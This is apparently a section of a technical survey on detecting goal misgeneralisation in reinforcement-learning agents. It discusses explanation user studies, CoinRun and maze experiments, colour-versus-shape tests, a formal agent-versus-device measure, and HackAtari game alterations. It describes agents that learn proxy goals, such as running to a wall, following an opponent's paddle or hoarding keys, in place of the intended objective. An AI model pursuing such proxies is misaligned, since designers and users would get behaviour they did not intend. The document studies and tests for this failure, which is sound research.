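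A tester who suspects a proxy goal wants to know what the policy is pursuing rather than how well it plays. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes testing directly whether an explanation helps with this. Researchers train agents on different reward functions and ask people to identify each agent's goal, even when that goal makes no sense to a person.

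Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people could identify a policy's goal in a small version of Pac-Man. One policy had learned to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost. Participants saw either "strategic states", intermediate goals that many of the policy's likely paths pass through, or decision rules extracted from the policy. In 32 usable responses, people identified the goal significantly more often from strategic states than from decision rules (p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of the decision rules. The test was fairly easy, though, because there were only two sensible goals to choose from.

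Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, made it harder. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Then 100 people tried to identify the goals from four kinds of explanation:

| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting from a similar situation in training | 53.0% |
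| Text and a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| An importance map for the next action | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the two explanations that covered only the next action were close to useless for this purpose. Towers and colleagues did not test critical states, but showing people isolated ones may work no better, because a single state with the chosen action contains much the same information as a sentence describing that action.

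People were also bad at recognising the agent that was trying to die. With the videos, they identified it 45% of the time and mistook it for a pill-eating or surviving agent 49% of the time. With the importance maps, their most common answer was that it wanted to eat dots. Based on the answers about the next action, Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat. Expected rewards made the goal of dying easier to identify (50.5% correct), but probably because it was the only goal with negative rewards.

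Confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy. People who saw a sentence describing the next action and were "very confident" in their answer were right 20.8% of the time, but with the videos, more confident people were generally more accurate. Amir and Amir had already found that confidence did not reliably match performance. In one comparison, people chose the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may not realise how much a short summary leaves out. Before relying on people's judgement of a policy, a tester should therefore ask them questions with known answers rather than ask whether they feel they understand it.

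### Should anyone trust a good policy with senseless critical states?

Huang and colleagues leave open what to do if a policy performs very well in training but its critical states make no sense. They suspect that people should not trust it, because it probably cannot handle some states outside the training distribution.

The corridor gives a simple case in which they would be right. Suppose the coin is in cell 5 and the agent always starts in cell 3. The policy steps right from cells 3 and 4 but left from cells 1 and 2, and it earns the highest possible return in training, 0.9. With accurate action values, stepping right from cell 3 is worth 0.9 and stepping left is worth 0, because the agent would then walk to the left-hand wall and stay there. The largest value minus the mean is 0.45, compared with only 0.086 for a policy that turns round after a wrong step. This policy does not turn round,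 so it will fail if it ever starts in cell 2. A person would probably still regard cell 3 as a false alarm, because the agent has plenty of time to turn round.

The empty crossing may be a more realistic example. If pedestrians in training always used crossings, a policy could learn to stop for the painted stripes. It would score well, but this shortcut would cause both a false alarm (treating an empty crossing as critical) and an omission (failing to stop for someone who crosses elsewhere).

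The hunch may be wrong because critical states can look senseless for harmless reasons. Suppose another policy steps right from every cell, but its critic was never trained on cell 2 and wrongly estimates that stepping left from cell 3 is worth 0. Cell 3 produces the same false alarm, although this policy would fetch the coin from cell 2. The critic's mistake changes the list of critical states but not the policy's actions. Always selecting the top 10% of states can also produce false alarms.

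The person's expectations may also be wrong. Luss and colleagues remark that one odd-looking strategic state explains the policy, not human intuition. A policy with an unusual but effective strategy may have different critical states from those a person would expect. This is more plausible in a complicated task that people do not fully understand than at a pedestrian crossing.

There is little direct evidence either way. In the driving study, at least two of the worse policy's ten critical states were false alarms, and it failed in simple traffic even though its crash rate was similar to the better policy's. All of the better policy's critical states looked reasonable. This fits the hunch, but the study compared only two policies, and the worse one had less than a third as much training, which could explain both the false alarms and the failures. Its failures also occurred in the same simulator,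 so they do not show that it would generalise worse to conditions outside training. Amir and Amir's doubts about how weak agents judge importance do not answer the open question, which is about an agent that scores well.

A better test would be to train many policies to about the same return, have people count the errors in each policy's critical states, and then measure how much each policy's return falls in new conditions. If the hunch is right, return should fall more for the policies with more errors. None of these user studies made that comparison.

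Until someone does, the hunch seems a good reason to withhold trust but a weak reason to reject a policy. Deploying a policy that cannot handle an ordinary situation usually does more harm than delaying a good one for further tests. A senseless critical state also suggests which tests to run. The tester can start the corridor agent in cell 2, or put a pedestrian in the car's road where there is no crossing. Trusting a policy because its critical states seem sensible is much less safe, because Frost and colleagues' participants saw an agent do well in its critical states and still could not recognise how it behaved in the next room.

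## Separating the intended goal from goals that merely coincide with it

People who saw explanations of Ms. Pac-Man agents often named the wrong goal. A tester who suspects a proxy goal can instead put the policy in a distinguishing situation, such as the corridor with the coin in cell 1, and record where it goes. In a richer environment, the tester would take roughly these steps:

1. List the features that accompanied reward in training. In the corridor, these include the coin, the right-hand end and the act of walking right.
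2. Build new situations in which at least two of these features come apart, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the finished policy there many times, with no further training, and record which feature it reaches, if any.
4. Estimate how often a policy that ignored a feature would reach it by accident, and compare.

Testers can only test the features they think to list, and a language model can help them think of more. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, described a maze task to GPT-4 and gave it sample runs in which the agent's target, a piece of cheese, always lay in or near the top-right corner. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 identified that nothing in training distinguished the cheese from its location. But the problem was simple and the researchers already knew about it, so the figure doesn't show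 how well a language model would find a coincidence that nobody had noticed.

### Wrong goals and lost abilities

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both a capability failure and goal misgeneralisation in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, another player sometimes visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow that player. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. It showed goal misgeneralisation when they replaced the other player with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the anti-expert around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe them. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random,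 so its competence made the outcome worse.

The two failures may also need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned model of its environment and a learned estimate of the reward. Improving the model of the environment would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward estimate is biased, the policy would then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

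Scoring the policy on the proxy goal as well can distinguish the failures. In the corridor, a policy that had learned "go right" would score well on reaching the right-hand end, while the broken policy that shuffles back and forth would not. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applies this check to its distinguishing levels. On those levels, proxy return was high where true return was low, even though the proxy's reward was not used in training.

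Shah and colleagues add the condition that a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if a little extra training would enable the policy to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. For example, if the agent's camera cannot register the coin, running past it is a capability failure. The distinction seems sensible, but a tester who only observes the finished policy cannot apply it, because it requires retraining a copy. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

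### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play video games from screen images, using PPO, a common actor-critic method. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random accessible places after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

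The agent still collected some coins, because a coin may lie directly in its path. To estimate how often this happens by accident, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and measured how often the agent still touched it. The agent collected visible coins more often than it touched invisible ones, so seeing the coin had some effect on its behaviour.

Later replications suggest that the coin attracts agents only weakly, if at all. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents with a different method and a network with memory. These agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they hit it only by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%.

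Chance cannot explain that difference across so many levels, but skill can, because the trained agent avoided monsters and lava and so survived to pass more coins. The version with an invisible coin is a better baseline because the same policy plays both versions, so skill is the same in each. In one level, Armstrong and colleagues also found their agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

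Small changes to training largely removed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralisation became much rarer, and more randomisation helped further. With 100,000 training levels, that is about 2,000 levels in which running to the end could miss the reward. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of a level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. So these policies could easily have learned to fetch the coin. But this remedy only works if the designers know which feature to vary.

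### The critic valued the wall, and the actor ran through it

Langosco and colleagues tested in CoinRun whether the critic's estimates reveal what the policy is pursuing. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Importance maps also highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

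To test whether the actor pursued what the critic rated highly, the researchers made the end wall permeable. If it did, the agent would stop at the wall. Instead, it walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, even though they share the part of the network that processes the image.

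The actor and critic can learn different goals because PPO uses the critic only during training, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The trained actor runs without it. In training, the coin was always next to a wall that the agent could not pass, so an actor that moved right earned the full reward, and a critic that valued the wall gave accurate estimates. Training therefore produced no signal that would correct either one.

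The result is a problem for tests that rely on value estimates. A tester who read the critic's values would predict that the agent stops at the wall, and would be wrong every time. A list of critical states based on those values would probably also omit the moment the agent runs past the coin.

The gap may be smaller for soft actor-critic, which Huang and colleagues used, because it trains the actor to match the critic's action values. Langosco and colleagues tested only PPO. With either method, a tester can use the critic to decide where to look but should judge the policy by what the actor does there.

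### Cheese in the corner, and too many keys

In CoinRun, going right is a simple habit that might not count as pursuing a goal. Randomly generated mazes are a stronger test, because an agent needs different routes to reach the same place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the top-right corner of such mazes. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and found its way to the corner.

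They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with a larger region were more likely to find cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large. Nait El Barj and Sautory also found, using the same set-up, that their ordinary agent learned to go for the cheese when the region was large. Exceptions therefore seem to help less here than in CoinRun, perhaps because heading for the corner is still a good start when the cheese is close to it.

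In these experiments, the proxy coincided perfectly or almost perfectly with the goal. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the proxy was only a useful step towards the goal. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth having, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed its inventory.

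A tester who looks only at the return could easily miss this, because with the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 20 steps reduces the value of a chest by about 2%. The order in which the agent collects things is much clearer evidence of what it is pursuing.

### Colour, shape or a colour channel

In another maze test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location could not be the proxy. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out mazes in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem). The agent seems to have learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape.

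In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result by training over 1,000 agents. They first found a flaw in the test. Shrinking the screen image before the agent sees it made lines vanish about 50% of the time and gems about 20%, so the agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it could not see the line.

They redrew the objects so that both stayed visible and used smaller mazes without dead ends. They also found that an agent steps on an invisible object on its way to another about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. Most of the 100 agents they trained in this version strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so visibility did not fully explain the preference.

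The pattern changed when they offered a green line instead. Many agents now chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how a computer stores colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

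| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | visible | visible | invisible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |
| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |

Suppose an agent has learned to find its goal in the green channel. If it is offered a yellow gem and a red line, it detects only the gem and chooses it. If it is offered a yellow gem and a green line, it detects both and may choose the line because of its shape. In both tests the agent is looking for something bright in the green channel, even though it seems to care about colour in the first and shape in the second.

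The evidence for this is good but incomplete. In mazes with black backgrounds, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents. Some agents did not fit the pattern, including one that preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem.

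Differences between seeds also limit what a tester can conclude from a few training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found only one that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a behaviour appears in one agent in 512, a tester who trains ten agents has only about a 2% chance of seeing it. A test result therefore applies only to the policy tested, and a retrained copy needs its own test.

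### Goal-seeker or fixed device

In all these experiments, a person decided that the agent's behaviour was competent and directed at something. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test, based on Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two ways of predicting a path. A device is a fixed rule that maps what the system observes to an action. An agent, in this sense, chooses actions that help it reach some goal. Let $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ be the probability of the path $\tau$ averaged over all the devices under consideration, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ its probability averaged over all the goals. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

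$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Orseau and colleagues illustrate this in a grid with four coloured balloons and four possible moves. A device observes only what kind of cell is in front of it and which move it made last. An agent heads for one balloon but makes a mistake with some unknown probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. If it makes the single best move at all $T$ steps, averaging over $\varepsilon$ gives

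$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^T \, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{T+1}$$

For example, suppose something already moving right takes ten more steps to the right across empty cells and reaches the red balloon. The goal of reaching the red balloon gives this path a probability of 1/11. With four equally likely balloons, that goal contributes 1/44 to $p_{\text{agt}}$. Orseau and colleagues' formula for devices gives a $p_{\text{dev}}$ of $3! \times 10!/13!$, or 1/286. The probability that this is an agent is therefore at least 0.87. The device explanation gives the path a lower probability because it initially treats every move from an empty cell as equally likely, while the goal of reaching the red balloon already implies moving right.

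Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. They tried this in a 20 × 20 grid, where every accessible square was a possible goal. The paths came from simple scripts that imitated each kind of behaviour, not from trained policies:

| Path | −log p(agent) | −log p(device) | P(agent) |
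|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower negative log-likelihood means a better explanation. In the capability-failure row, the device explanation is better by 3, so

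$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{e^{-72}}{e^{-72}+e^{-69}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{3}} \approx 0.05$$

The table gives 0.0674, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.6. Rounding can explain this, since 72 and 69 may each be off by up to half a unit.

The script for this row imitates a policy that has memorised one route. It starts away from that route and takes 50 random steps, unless it meets the route, which it then follows to the goal. Any particular sequence of 50 random moves has probability $4^{-50}$, a negative log of 69.3, so the device explanation predicts the path about as well as guessing. The verdict "device" means only that no goal explains the path well, not that a fixed rule does.

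The test works in these clear cases, but it is hard to apply to a game like CoinRun. Scoring a candidate goal requires computing the best action for that goal in every state, which is easy for 400 squares. In CoinRun, a goal could depend on anything in the image, so nobody can list the possible goals or say beforehand how likely each one is. Devices have a similar problem, because almost every image is new, so a table of past observations would predict very little. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable.

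*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a related ratio, which compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that success on an easy task is weak evidence of a goal, because many policies would succeed at it. In its experiments, measured goal-directedness fell as the task became easier.

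### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked more closely at one of Langosco and colleagues' maze policies. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some square, so the policy had to choose between them.

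The policy reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so "it goes to the corner" describes it poorly. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the point where the routes diverge to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The policy was less likely to go for the cheese when these distances were greater. For an agent that maximised its discounted return, only the number of steps would matter. This policy also seemed to respond to the straight-line distance to the cheese, even with a wall in between. Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy has more than one goal and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

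The researchers found this from behaviour alone. They also examined a layer inside the network with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called activations. In 11 of the channels, they could see that high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the policy used these channels, they replaced the values with those from another maze. The policy's most likely action where the routes parted changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

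The researchers could also steer the policy by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and putting real cheese in the chosen place worked better than any edit. Other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

A policy that walks past the cheese might fail to recognise it outside the corner, and behaviour alone can't exclude this. This policy did represent the cheese's position elsewhere in the maze, which rules out that explanation and makes a wrong goal more likely than a lost ability. But the evidence comes mostly from one network, and the researchers picked out the channels by eye. The 11% of changed actions also suggests that these channels carry some other information.

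### When several goals fit the same behaviour

The main objection to these tests is that they can show that a policy does not pursue the intended goal without showing what it does pursue. Running to the end of a CoinRun level fits both "move right" and "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this and say that, for their purposes, it is enough that a plausible proxy exists. That is fair if the tester only wants to know whether to reject the policy, but predicting its behaviour elsewhere requires knowing which proxy it follows.

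Further tests can narrow the possibilities, as the permeable wall did:

| Possible goal | Coin moved to mid-level | End wall made permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | goes to the coin | no clear prediction |
| Go to the wall | runs to the end | stays at the wall |
| Move right | runs to the end | goes through the wall |
| What the agent did | generally ran to the end | went through, 114 times out of 114 |

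"Get as far as possible from the start" also fits both results. A tester could check for it by starting the agent at the right-hand end, where "move right" would keep it pressed against the wall and "get far from the start" would send it left. But a level like that is so unfamiliar that the policy might stop acting competently. As a tester tries to separate more proxies, the situations become stranger, and it gets harder to tell whether the policy has the wrong goal or has lost an ability.

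Some policies behave in ways that no simply described goal fits. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present almost the whole time. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. But it did not always prefer shields to apples, so its behaviour lay somewhere between the intended goal and the most extreme proxy.

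A narrower goal can fit a good policy's behaviour better than the intended goal does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes an optimal policy in an environment with several rewarded squares. The policy always went to the nearest ones, so a goal that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better than the real reward did. A tester who looked only for the best-fitting goal might wrongly conclude that this policy had learned a proxy.

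A more systematic approach is to measure many choices and see whether they fit together. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then offered each agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. If an agent's preferences are consistent, a single score for each object should predict its choices:

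$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

For example, if three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and the first over the third 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores then correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This is impressive because training never required the agents to choose between objects. Scores like these can predict choices a tester has not tried, even if nobody can put the agent's goal into words.

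Shape mattered more than colour in these agents, unlike in the test with the yellow gem. The feature a policy follows therefore seems to depend on the details of the objects and the training. Brown and Young also trained some agents in two stages, with a different goal object in each. Features of the first object still attracted these agents after the second stage, even when the second object did not share them. A tester who lists the features that accompanied reward should therefore cover every stage of training, including those whose goal the designers later replaced.

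## Making the task easier and comparing the policy with people

A policy may fail in an unfamiliar situation because that situation is harder. If a tester doubles the speed of every enemy in a video game and the score halves, the policy may have learned what its designers wanted but still be too slow. People would probably score lower too. A lower score on a harder version of the task is therefore weak evidence about what the policy learned.

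A tester can make the task easier instead. In the corridor, moving the coin from cell 5 to cell 2 puts it one step from the agent's start in cell 3 rather than two, so the best possible return rises from 0.9 to 1. The return of "go right" falls from 0.9 to 0, and difficulty can't explain that drop. An easier version is informative only if it breaks the link between the suspected cue and success. Moving the coin to cell 4 also makes the task easier, but both policies still reach it.

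Researchers can easily calculate the best return in the corridor, but they can't in most video games, so they ask people to play both the original game and the altered one. If people score at least as well on the altered game, it is probably no harder than the original.

### The argument in steps

Blüml and colleagues apply this method to Atari games. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policy scores well on the original game.
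2. Without further training, it scores much worse on an altered version.
3. People who have practised the original game score as well or better on the altered version, so the alteration did not make the game harder.
4. The policy therefore relied on something other than the skills the game requires.

The scores directly establish the first two steps, but the third needs support from a study with human players. The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the list leaves out. One is that a version no harder for people is no harder for a neural network that has learned the task. The other is that the policy can still perceive what it needs. An agent that can't detect a recoloured ball will miss it, however well it had learned to play.

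Even if both assumptions hold, the policy may have failed because its network produces arbitrary actions for images unlike those in training, rather than because it followed a simple shortcut. The argument is strongest when the tester names a cue beforehand and the policy fails as it would if it relied on that cue.

### Following the opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. A policy can therefore play well by copying the opponent.

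In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered this shortcut in agents trained with PPO. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agent could not even catch the ball, which was still on the screen. The importance maps described earlier had looked sensible because a good player might also watch the ball and both paddles.

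Hiding a paddle also makes the image unfamiliar, so the policy might fail for that reason alone. Another alteration keeps every object visible and changes only how the opponent moves. The opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, and moves again once the agent has returned the ball. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 40 and the ball reaches the agent's side at height 90. Normally the opponent would have followed the ball to about 90. Now it is still at 40, so a policy that copies its height misses by 50. The game should be slightly easier for a player who watches the ball, because the opponent starts late for the next shot.

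Blüml and colleagues measured the effect on several kinds of agent. DQN is a method that learns action values, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method that used a more complex network. A game of Pong ends with a score between −21 and 21:

| Player | Ordinary opponent | Opponent that freezes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, seeing only the objects | 18 | 12 |
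| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random actions | −20.6 | −20.6 |

The PPO and DQN agents went from winning easily to losing heavily. IMPALA's score fell by only three points, so training on Pong does not always produce the shortcut. A PPO agent that saw the objects with the background masked out also kept most of its score, even though it could see the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut. They built agents that choose actions from a list of objects and the relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. When they deleted the relations involving the opponent's position and trained an agent on the rest, it no longer had the problem. This supports their explanation better than a fall in score alone would, because it links the failure to a specific cue.

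### Altering Atari games through their memory

The altered opponent belongs to HackAtari, a collection of variations on Atari games that began with *HackAtari* (2024). Blüml and colleagues describe a later version. The games' source code is not public, so the program overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. To freeze the Pong opponent, it reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, writes back the opponent's previous vertical position.

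The collection has more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. Some change only the appearance of objects, and others change the gameplay. The researchers tested agents from six training methods, most of them already published. After playing 200 million frames of the original game, each agent played 30 episodes of each version without further training. Each agent learned a single game, so the results may not apply to general models trained on many tasks.

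Six of the results show how much the effect varies:

| Game and alteration | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing: player's boxer coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
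| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a busy road. When the cars were stopped, people scored about twice as many points, but the PPO agent lost most of its score and the DQN agent scored nothing.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey, but she also earns points by punching the monkeys that attack her. Blüml and colleagues say that agents prioritise killing enemies over rescuing the joey. A policy that hunts monkeys is partly doing what its designers rewarded. Without monkeys, however, the best way to score is to pick up fruit and reach the joey, and the agents did neither. Their score of 0 does not show whether they waited for monkeys or got stuck. Delfosse and colleagues found that an object-based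 agent reached the joey every time after they added their own guidance to its training.

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play from each result and calculate the relative change:

$$\text{change} = \frac{A - O}{|O|}$$

Here $O$ is the player's margin over random play on the original game, and $A$ is the margin on the altered one. By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human study, and the other methods did worse. Bowling appears to be one of the ten, even though IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, because random play scored 90 on the altered version.

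The percentages can also exaggerate changes for weak players. In Pong, people gained three points and IMPALA lost three. But people started so close to random play that their change is +55%, while IMPALA's is −10%. Comparing raw scores avoids this problem and still favours people. The PPO agent outscored people on 12 of the 15 original games but on only 2 of the altered ones.

### Whether the altered games were really easier

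The paper gives the number of people in the study as 128 in one place and 134 in another. The figure of 128 is almost certainly right because, according to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who stopped playing, skipped a phase or had technical problems. With 128 people, there were between eight and nine per game.

Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes and then played one altered version for 15 minutes. The researchers avoided recruiting professional players, whose general skill at video games might have hidden the effect of an alteration. They paid a bonus for high scores.

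People did better on 13 of the 15 altered games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the alteration adds police cars but makes robberies more valuable, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had learned a safe route that the new maze did not allow, and still conclude that all 15 alterations are simplifications. That seems too strong for these two games, because the argument requires that people do not get worse. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on both. Without them, it still lost that much on 8 of the remaining 13 games.

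Some of the improvement on the other games may have come from practice rather than from the altered version being easier, because everyone played the original first. A control group that played the original twice would show how much. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the altered version, while the agents' networks stayed fixed, so it would be fairer to compare the agents with people's first minute or two. The instructions also gave people an advantage. For example, the page for Freeway told them that all the cars had stopped.

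The altered version of Asterix, which replaces the player's character with Obelix, also seems to have changed the scoring. People's average score rose from 1,358 to 20,384, but the score of random play rose too, from 219 to 2,062, so each object was probably worth more. If so, people's higher score does not show that the game became easier.

These doubts matter little in the clearest cases, such as Freeway. It is obvious from the rules that stopped cars make the road easier to cross, and people's scores improved by far more than the uncertainty in the averages. The doubts matter more for Pong, where people improved by only three points and lost badly in both versions. A better reason to think the altered Pong is no harder is that the opponent has less time to reach the ball.

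### Broken perception or a wrong strategy

The altered Boxing game changes only the colour of one boxer, yet every method's score fell from between 77 and 99 to below 0. The agents may have been unable to find their own boxer, so the drop doesn't show that they had learned the wrong goal. The PPO agents received the screen in greyscale, so two colours that people distinguish easily could have been almost identical in their input. If so, people and agents weren't facing the same task.

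Results from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, suggest that perception is at least part of the problem. Recolouring all the bricks red made no real difference to the PPO agent, which scored 391 before and 413 after. When the researchers coloured the ball and paddle red instead, its score fell to 4. The agent could handle an unfamiliar image but failed when the change affected the objects it had to track, as a policy with the right strategy and a poor ball detector also would.

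Blüml and colleagues answer this objection with their object-based agents. Some receive the objects' positions directly, and others see simplified images that show only the objects, so recolouring has little effect on them. If perception were the whole problem, these agents should also cope when the gameplay changes, but they lost much of their performance on most such changes. For example, none of them scored anything in Kangaroo when its dangers were removed.

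SCoBots, the agents from Delfosse and colleagues that choose actions from relations between objects, had the best results. They first learn with a small neural network, which the researchers then convert into a decision tree. Their losses were below 30% on 9 of the 15 games. One object-based agent improved in Freeway with the cars stopped, from 30 crossings to 41. Blüml and colleagues conclude that describing the world in terms of objects helps but isn't enough.

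That answers the objection about recolouring, but gameplay changes can be unfamiliar too. Ordinary Freeway never contains a road full of stationary cars, so training gives a network no direct evidence about what to do there. The failures also depend on details that seem unimportant to a person. In another version, the cars stop at the edge of the screen. The PPO agent scored 39 in that version and 8 in the one people played, while IMPALA scored 11 and 35. So we can't simply say that either agent can or can't cross when the cars are stopped. Robot benchmarks that move objects or the camera also make it hard to tell a wrong strategy from unfamiliar input.

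People also bring knowledge that the agents never had a chance to learn. They know that a stationary car won't run them over, and they can read that the goal is to reach the joey. Their success shows that the altered game is easy for someone with that knowledge, but not that a network could have learned to play it from the original game alone. Blüml and colleagues largely accept this. They use "intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to such simplifications, and they argue that designers should build more human-like assumptions into agents. That reply is reasonable if the question is whether the finished policy understands the task as a person does, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the training method, which had less information than people did.

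The alterations also differ in size, and Blüml and colleagues list the lack of a common scale of difficulty as a limitation. Counting changed pixels would not provide one, because even a tiny change can lower the score sharply. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel reduced the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them by three reduced it to 475. Many people would not notice the shift. The number of games on which an agent fails therefore depends heavily on which alterations the testers chose, and does not measure how much the agent understands. The researchers also warn that if the collection becomes popular, developers may produce agents that handle these alterations but still fail on others.

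A pass is limited evidence in the same way. IMPALA scored about the same in the shooting game StarGunner after the researchers removed the mountains, so it did not need the mountains, but it could still depend on anything else that stayed the same.

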